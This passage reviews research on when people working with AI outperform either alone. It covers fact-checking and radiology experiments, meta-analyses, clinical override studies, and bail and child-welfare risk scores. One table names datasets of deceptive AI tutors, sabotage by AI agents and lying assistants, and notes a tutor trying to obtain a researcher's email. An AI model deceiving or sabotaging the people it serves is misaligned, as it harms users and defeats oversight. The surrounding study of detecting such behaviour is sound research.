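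A final round with practised raters provides a better comparison, because groups with and without help again worked at the same time:

| Round | What people saw on the uncertain sentences | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing from the AI | 89.3% |
| Extra round, open to earlier raters | Search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Final | Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Final | Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
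| Final | The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Final | The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. This alone brought the whole system to 90.3%, halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain more than half of the difference, because the majority votes in the final round combined fewer opinions per sentence (about 3.6, down from about 5.5), and larger votes are usually more accurate. Quotations added only 0.2 points in the final round, which could be due to chance.

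Showing everything, including confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. As people improve, deferring to a fact-checker that is right 60% of the time corrects fewer of their mistakes and overturns more of their correct answers.

Selective automation has better support than quotations because its benefit appeared in every round, even with unaided raters. However, Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. The AI is also old now, and people would outperform a better fact-checker on fewer sentences.

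### Whether people open the evidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants over-relied on the AI less when sources were present, but they clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They may therefore have been responding to the names of the sources rather than their contents.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. The researchers left out the names of the sources. The AI's verdict was correct for half of the claims. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third read no real explanation. Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, an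 option the researchers added after pilot sessions.

Far more people read the evidence than in Kim and colleagues' experiment. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. It probably helped that the documents were easy to reach and that participants were asked to evaluate an AI, with up to five minutes per claim and little else to do. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at work has less reason to check the evidence.

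Explanations reduced how much people read. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. But this did not clearly make their decisions worse. Across all groups, participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly change either figure.

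This result conflicts with Si and colleagues' finding that explanations cause over-reliance even when people also have the source passages. Warren and colleagues' explanations quoted the documents and showed how each quotation affected the verdict, which may have made mistakes easier to find. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. The response options may also have mattered, because participants who doubted the AI could ask for more research without judging whether the claim was true. This made rejecting a prediction easier than in an ordinary true-or-false task.

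After each claim, participants marked what they had based their decision on, and could choose more than one answer:

| Basis for the decision | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 68% |
| AI's explanation | 52% |
| AI's verdict | 41% |
| AI's certainty | 31% |
| Own knowledge | 20% |

People may not know exactly what influenced them, but the high figure for evidence fits how often they opened the documents. The experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions, because everyone had access to evidence. It also can't show that people judged the documents well. The documents had no source names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability, so invented figures might have convinced them just as easily.

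Participants who trusted the AI more said they used evidence less often (a correlation of −0.29) and explanations more often (0.26). Warren and colleagues also report a positive correlation between trust and following the AI's predictions across all participants (0.43), but a negative one within each of the three groups. Both can hardly be true, because the groups had similar levels of trust and followed the AI about equally often. One set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

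People can also check in ways that don't test the answer. In an experiment on chatbots and information search, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but over-reliance persisted (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026). Some participants checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Even a source that looks independent can mislead if the AI selected it to support its answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatology physicians gave up correct answers much more often when they thought a cited source supported the model's wrong answer.

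### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

One recent experiment appears to contradict the evidence against explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. GPT-4 was given the same descriptions and scans, so the radiologists had no contextual information that it lacked.

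| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

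Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation, and followed correct ones at least as often. But in the experiments by Si, Irons and Jain and their colleagues, people who read an AI's reasoning became worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

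Expertise could explain the difference. Radiologists can check each step of the reasoning against the scan and their knowledge of the disease, so step-by-step reasoning may be verifiable for them in Fok and Weld's sense. Members of the public reading about an unfamiliar topic can judge little more than whether the explanation sounds consistent. Spitzer and colleagues favour this kind of account. They also suggest that the list of five diagnoses made radiologists less likely to think of others.

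But GPT-4 also gave better answers when it reasoned step by step, so those radiologists received better advice as well as a different explanation. The evidence that the format itself helped is mixed. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant benefit, though they object that this excludes the cases where AI made the most difference. When they instead kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did best.

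There is also little evidence that radiologists could resist bad reasoning. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong for only four of the 20 patients, and 23 radiologists saw those diagnoses. The 30% can't be compared with the 65% of Si and colleagues' participants who gave the wrong answer when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, because the radiologists typed their answers freely instead of choosing between true and false. Someone who ignores the AI will still often match its wrong answer by chance on a true-or-false question, but seldom when naming a rare disease.

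GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including the one with step-by-step reasoning. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to give radiologists the same diagnosis for the same patient and vary only the accompanying reasoning.

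## Results pooled across many studies and tasks

In the experiments so far, the benefit of AI help varied with the task, the model and what people saw on the screen. A meta-analysis combines many such results to estimate the average effect and what makes it larger or smaller. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons between them.

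The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Experiments | Comparisons | People with AI against people alone | People with AI against the better of the two |
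|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | +0.73 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but not better than the better of people or AI working alone. Results varied widely. In 44% of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, people with AI scored higher than either alone, though some of these results are probably due to chance. Creation tasks, such as writing a text, had better results than decision tasks, but their estimate of +0.19 comes from few comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

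### Why it matters who is better alone

People who are better than the AI could achieve complementarity more often even if they were no better than others at knowing when to trust themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that they are better at this. Suppose people keep their answer in 85% of the disagreements where they are right and switch in 40% of those where the AI is right, which is roughly what doctors in Siena did when they classified electrocardiograms.

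If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors, these habits give 77.5% accuracy, worse than the AI alone. If the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, the same habits give 82%, better than either alone. Mostly keeping their own answers does people little harm when they are right more often than the AI.

### What the averages leave out

Vaccaro and colleagues recorded many features of each experiment, including the type of data and whether participants were experts, but not whether participants had facts the AI lacked or could look up evidence. The paper therefore doesn't show how many experiments gave people either.

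This limits what the average implies for people with their own information. If few experiments provided such information, the −0.23 mostly describes people who judged the same material as the AI. If many did, the average suggests extra information is seldom enough. Someone would have to check the 74 papers to find out how many did. The closest substitute in the data is whether participants were experts, which made no significant difference.

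Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made an assessment that was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. But in another, people who edited AI-written summaries produced slightly worse ones than people who wrote their own.

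### Newer experiments

AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 update, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. Excluding the experiments with the most unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

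The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI. In the earlier data, the AI alone did better than people alone in 67% of comparisons. Raising that share to about 80% would have lowered the average to −0.35 without any change in how well people used the AI.

In the update, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, and those that provided explanations had larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses to test, because they compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons. The features also overlap, so an experiment that provides explanations may differ from others in its task or participants.

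AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different company also checked samples of 30, and it agreed with 83% of the decisions made from full texts and found no wrong numbers. These checks are small, and two models can make the same mistake, but the overall pattern matches the one the researchers found by hand in 2024.

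### One study with nine sets of questions

Pooled experiments differ in many ways, so the effect of the task is hard to isolate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) instead used one procedure on 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets. Their 420 participants had experience evaluating AI. They could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

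Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of the main analysis because the AI was right on 98% of its questions. They used part of the rest to set rules for choosing between the AI's answer and the majority answer of about three people, based on how confident each was. The table shows results for the remaining 952 questions under one of the two best rules.

| Dataset | People | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
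| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deceptive AI tutors) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
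| Web of Lies (AI assistants that lie) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four more correct answers, three of them on FACTS Search, and could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all the questions, so always choosing whichever was right would have given about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On the three deception datasets, its confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

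People and the AI made different kinds of mistakes on some of these tasks. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when a tutor tried to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links. A rule based on the type of threat might therefore work better than one based on confidence. However, Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading the results afterwards and have not tested such a rule.

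### Which suggestions people followed

Xu and colleagues also tested "top-2" assistance on the 191 questions where the AI was least confident. A new group of 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these that the researchers had kept for testing, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

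Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance. But under the test that Jain and colleagues used, over-reliance requires assisted people to do *worse* than unassisted ones where the AI is wrong, and on average they did not. Some individual questions do fit the description. Xu and colleagues sorted 77 of the 191 by comparing the majority answers of people with and without suggestions:

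| Pattern | Questions | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Proper reliance: people adopted a right suggestion | 24 | A long text in which the suggestion helped people find the relevant passage |
| Under-reliance: people missed a right suggestion | 20 | A long text on which people had already formed an opinion, or a right answer listed second |
| Over-reliance: both suggestions were wrong, and people lost a right answer | 15 | A tedious task or a matter of taste, such as which cartoon caption is funnier |
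| Proper robustness: both suggestions were wrong, but people were right | 18 | A fact or logic puzzle, often with a suggestion close to the right answer |

Their explanation is that suggestions help when checking them takes little effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes. The explanation is plausible, but each majority came from only about three people, so some questions are probably in the wrong row by chance.

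Being able to look up the answer did not reliably protect people from over-relying on AI suggestions. Eight of the 15 over-reliance questions came from FACTS Search, where people could have done so. On the 20 FACTS Search questions in the test set, suggestions raised individual accuracy from 32% to 37% but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 45% to 30%. If several people see the same wrong suggestion, they may make the same mistake, which a vote can't correct. Twenty questions are too few to show that this happened here.

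Another form of help split each question into steps and asked people to complete the ones where the AI was unsure. This raised the majority's accuracy on FACTS Search from 45% to 55%, but the majority got all 17 deception questions in the test set wrong. For one conversation with a deceptive tutor, the AI asked about gardening, the topic of the conversation, but not about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the steps didn't answer the original question.

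### When corrections outweigh mistakes

Campagner and colleagues set out exactly what complementarity requires. Their earlier condition, that people must be right in more than half of the cases where they override the AI, assumes that people always keep an answer they share with it. The general version also allows for people who change a shared answer. To beat the AI, they need

AI errors avoided − correct AI answers rejected > shared right answers abandoned − shared wrong answers corrected

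People are more accurate with an AI's help than alone when the errors it helps them correct outnumber the right answers they give up for its wrong ones. Complementarity requires that they also be more accurate than the AI alone. These conditions follow from counting right answers, so no experiment could refute them, but they can help show where a team loses accuracy.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies in which doctors answered, saw the AI's advice and answered again. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

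| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Kept own right answer when AI was wrong | Switched from own wrong answer when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
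| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Complementarity appeared in exactly the three studies where doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone, which matches the meta-analysis. The studies of inflammatory lesions and ulcerative colitis suggest why. Doctors in both switched to the AI's right answers equally often, and those in the colitis study were slightly worse at rejecting its wrong ones. Yet only the colitis study showed complementarity, because its doctors started out more accurate than the AI.

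Like the electrocardiogram case, the other three failures fit Campagner and colleagues' "dominance trap" poorly. In all four, doctors kept about 85% or more of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's answer in at most 41% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. Making these doctors more sceptical of the AI would probably have made them less accurate.

All seven studies asked doctors for an answer before showing them the advice. This may have made doctors reluctant to change their answers, but it can't explain the differences between the studies. Doctors followed good advice most readily in the studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, the only two that used a real AI instead of a simulated one. Seven studies are too few to show whether using a real AI mattered.

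### Is complementarity a good yardstick?

Complementarity is often treated as the goal of human-AI teams, but it is a yes-or-no measure that ignores the size of the difference. Xu and colleagues' four extra correct answers out of 952 would count as complementarity. A team that made no mistakes would not achieve it if the AI alone also made none. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that a finding of complementarity applies to one dataset. It may not hold after the model is updated, and it can hide worse results for some groups of patients.

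Effect sizes avoid the all-or-nothing problem, but they don't show whether a gain is worth its cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose measuring the gain as

gain = error of the better party alone − error of the team

and weighing it against the extra time, effort and training it requires. Each institution would decide how much gain justifies the cost. They give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of a software tool. The two usually agree, and working through the remaining cases together improves accuracy slightly. But every extra check takes up the examiner's time and has to withstand questioning in court, so pursuing the gain everywhere would delay other cases.

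They reply to the objections by keeping complementarity as one piece of evidence about whether a way of working is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate answers in the cases where people use it. A patient can reasonably accept a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI if their way of working is reliable. Evidence for this includes a record of the two together outperforming either alone, as well as proper validation, staff training and monitoring after updates. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. The forensic laboratory can be reliable with almost no complementarity, while a student who often catches a chatbot's mistakes may achieve complementarity and still be a poor source of answers.

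This is a sensible way to judge a hospital or a laboratory, but Ferrario and colleagues do not say how much weight to give each kind of evidence, so two regulators could look at the same record and disagree. The fact-checker also still can't tell from it whether to overrule the AI on the next statement.

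## What the records of deployed systems show

Researchers can usually score every decision in an experiment because they know the right answer to every case, but in real workplaces the decision often determines whether anyone learns the answer. When a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes (the "labels") exist only for some decisions.

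### Why an override is hard to judge

Suppose a risk score recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge jails 20 of them anyway. Of the 80 she releases, 12 (15%) commit new offences. If the other 20 would have offended at the same rate, she jailed 17 people needlessly to prevent three from offending. But she may have jailed them because they had threatened witnesses, which the score leaves out. If 12 of those 20 would have offended, most of her overrides were right. The court's records of new offences would be the same in both cases.

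In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 bail judges with a risk score. The share of judges who did worse than the score ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Researchers need an experiment or something close to one to narrow such a range. Examples include a computer fault that shows staff the wrong prediction, a court that assigns cases to judges almost at random, and a trial that randomises who sees the prediction.

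### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong score

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from government records. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Staff could also read the records themselves, and they had the caller's account, which the model did not use.

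After the launch, a software fault made the system read some records as zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates the scores staff should have seen and compares them with what staff did.

| What staff saw | Share they investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
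| A case marked as needing approval to drop | 66% |
| A case marked this way by mistake | 57% |

Staff did respond to the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that the model would have marked for mandatory investigation, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But when the screen showed a score that was far too low for one of these cases, they investigated it about as often as when the score was right. They corrected scores that were too high less consistently, mainly in the highest range.

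Staff could have produced these results without noticing the errors, if they formed their own view from the call and the records and gave the score only moderate weight. Either way, their own information protected children from some of the system's mistakes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared most of these decisions with the model's corrected score, which can also be wrong about a child. They also had some independent evidence from the social workers who visited families. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations, compared with 15% for other scores in that range. This evidence covers only the calls that staff chose to investigate, so the selective labels problem remains.

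The staff were also well placed to catch this fault because they could see the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after a tool is in use would do as well. Most of the score errors were small, so the results for large errors come from relatively few cases.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

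Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, the judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The judges see a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain. In 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

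A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both predict it equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest scores. To calculate how that rule would perform, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

The court assigns cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so all judges see similar defendants. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would approximate the rate for the whole group. No judge did, but many came close. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated the calculation for defendants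 below each score cut-off to estimate the rule's misconduct rate at different levels of leniency.

They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the rule. Overall, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the rule. The result held when they counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so it does not seem to arise from judges caring more about serious crimes. For 69% of judges, releasing the same number of defendants at random would have led to less misconduct, though that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

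Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a lower figure for New York City, where the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is compatible with the higher figure, because Rambachan's estimate is a minimum, while the higher figure is an estimate of how many judges do worse than a particular score.

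### What distinguishes the better judges

The other 10% of judges did better than the score, so people with their own information can improve on a deployed model. Luck does not fully explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

Better judges did not override the score less often. They were no more experienced than the other judges and had similar politics, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues found that better and worse judges responded almost identically to the facts that the score also uses, such as age and criminal record.

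Better and worse judges differed in how they used contextual information. Worse judges were more likely to jail defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were less likely to respond to warnings, such as a court officer's note that the defendant might harm someone. In a survey, worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

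Worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed.

But the group labeled "better" probably includes some judges who did worse than the score. The researchers could not measure individual judges precisely, so they included anyone with less than a 90% probability of doing worse. The comparison shows which habits tend to accompany good overrides, but does not show that training judges to copy them would improve their decisions.

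These judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the model's data. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The result might be different in a court where judges learn more about each defendant.

Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same figures of 90% and 10%.

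### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing a score helps judges, which comparing judges with the score does not show. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where the trial took place, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

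Randomisation gets around the selective labels problem by letting researchers measure the change in false alarms without knowing which individuals were false alarms. Some people would commit no crime if released without bail. Releasing them without bail is correct, and requiring bail is a false alarm. Because the trial assigned cases at random, such people make up about the same share of cases with the score as without it. If the judge correctly releases three more of them per 100 cases when the score is available, there must be three fewer false alarms per 100 cases.

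The study found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, possibly because the score changed few of them. The judge's agreement with the score's recommendations rose by only 5.6 points, so even if most of the changed decisions were right, overall accuracy could not have improved much.

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. Even at the favourable end of that range, following the score's recommendations would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The comparison was inconclusive when they counted both kinds of error together, needless bail and the release of someone who then commits a crime. The evidence clearly favoured the judge only if needless bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release.

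The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that most bail judges do worse than a score. Angelova and colleagues set the score's cut-off to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations as issued, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A score can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. The courts, scores and decisions also differed, which may be another reason for the conflicting results.

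### Overrides in business

Most firms still let managers override data-driven tools because the managers might have information that the tools lack, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe an example at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms price the vast majority of products, but managers monitor the prices and can change them.

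Some evidence suggests that letting people override recommendations can lead to worse decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), as summarised by Angelova and colleagues, found that hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. If the managers' private information had been valuable enough, those who used it most should have hired better people. The finding leaves open whether occasional overrides help.

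A firm may have a good reason to keep managers involved even if their usual overrides lose money. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who knows what a textbook costs could have corrected the $23 million price. A manager who makes ordinary prices slightly worse might still be worth employing if they catch one such error, but an average over ordinary weeks would not include that benefit.

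### Testing whether decisions contain extra information

A person can have useful information and still make worse decisions than a model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for such information that needs only past cases, the decisions people made and the outcomes.

They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A doctor can ask the patient about this.

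The test has three steps:

1. Pair patients who are identical on all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, then count the errors across all pairs. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Compare the doctors' real decisions with the swapped ones. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping should make no difference on average.

A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. Of 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met both conditions. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed care. Guessing would have been right in about 22, so the doctors' result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

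The doctors had information the score lacked, but their overall accuracy would not have shown it. They were right about 55% of patients, compared with 60% for a rule that admits anyone with a score above 1. Both identified almost all the patients who needed care, but the rule admitted fewer who did not need it, so following the rule would arguably have led to better decisions.

One limit of the test is that its outcomes included urgent treatment in hospital, which a patient who has gone home cannot receive. The researchers reduced this problem by also counting deaths and later readmissions, but if being admitted makes treatment more likely, the doctors may have known less than some of the 42 pairs suggest. The result also applies only to the nine facts. A newer model that could read the patient's full notes might already have the doctors' extra information.

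*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the approach to college advisers, who learn about students' interests and struggles in meetings. Their decisions are harder to test because advisers help students in order to change the outcome. If the students they help get better grades, the advisers may have chosen the right students, or the help may simply have worked. The paper therefore treats a link between advisers' actions and students' results as necessary but not sufficient to show expertise.

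### Measuring how much the information is worth

Alur and colleagues' test shows whether people have extra information, but not how much it could improve decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* measures the possible improvement by comparing two ideal decision-makers, one who sees only the AI's prediction and one who also sees the person's judgement. In practice, researchers fit a statistical model for each, use it to choose the best action in every case, and compare the average results. The difference is the value of the person's information. The same method can measure what the AI adds to the person's judgement.

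In the running example, a person is right 70% of the time and an independent AI is right 80% of the time. An ideal decision-maker who sees only the AI's verdict has an average squared error of 0.160. Seeing the person's verdict as well lowers the error to 0.143, so the person's information is worth 0.017. But if only the number of right answers counts, the person's verdict adds nothing, because the best rule is still to follow the AI every time.

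*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* applies the method to hospital records of chest X-rays, using blood tests as the standard for whether patients had heart problems. For each of the five AI models tested, the model's predictions and the radiologists' written reports each contained information that the other lacked. Because the standard was a blood test, the result does not depend on whether other radiologists agreed.

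The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone. An earlier analysis, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), found that a flickering face was a useful sign of a fake, which the AI used well but people used too little, even after seeing the AI's prediction.

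### Information that would not change the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that audits of human expertise can overstate the usefulness of human review. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of a disease, and a doctor's examination will change this to either 5% or 15%. The examination is informative, but if the hospital treats only patients above 17%, it will not treat this patient whatever the doctor finds, so the examination has no value for that decision. If the threshold were 12%, the examination could change the decision.

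They define the value of a person's information as the average of

(best expected result given the AI and the person) − (expected result of keeping the AI's choice)

This is zero for a case unless something the person might report would change the best choice.

They tested the idea with five radiologists, five chest conditions and 500 X-rays. When missed diseases and false alarms were equally bad, the readings that improved the model's prediction more also tended to be more useful for the decision (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, so that treatment required a probability of disease above 83%, this correlation disappeared. Where radiologists disagreed most with the model, 97% of their opinions would not have changed the decision.

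That last figure comes from an unusual case, since doctors generally worry more about missing a disease than about raising a false alarm. When a miss was five times as bad as a false alarm, the figure was 28%. A hospital with those priorities could still benefit from most of the strongest disagreements. Shah and colleagues also treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so they could not credit a radiologist for noticing something that most of the others missed.

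The objection applies to the emergency doctors too. They had information that the risk score lacked, but this was visible in only 44 of 1,000 pairs. To judge whether reviewing every patient is worthwhile, a hospital would need to know how many decisions the information improves and how serious those decisions are.

### Where work and the laboratory differ

The bail results fit the laboratory evidence in two ways. Most judges made their decisions less accurate by departing from the score, as did the fact-checkers who overruled a confident AI. Also, having additional information did not guarantee a benefit, because the problem was often how people used it.

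The Dane County trial is less consistent with the pooled experiments, in which people usually do better with AI than without it. The judge showed no clear improvement, possibly because the judge's decisions changed only slightly. A 2025 analysis of a simple criminal-history score also provides little evidence about how judges would use a more informative model.

The child-welfare staff resisted wrong predictions better than most laboratory participants, but other officials have closely followed a tool after it changed. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a government detention system whose tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then made many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also reversed more of the officers' decisions to release. Officers may have treated the change as a new policy rather than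 a prediction to check against what they knew.

At work, a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. This is usually not true in the laboratory, where researchers pay participants for accuracy and nobody blames them for a mistake. Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that judges find it less risky to release someone when they can point to a tool that advised it.

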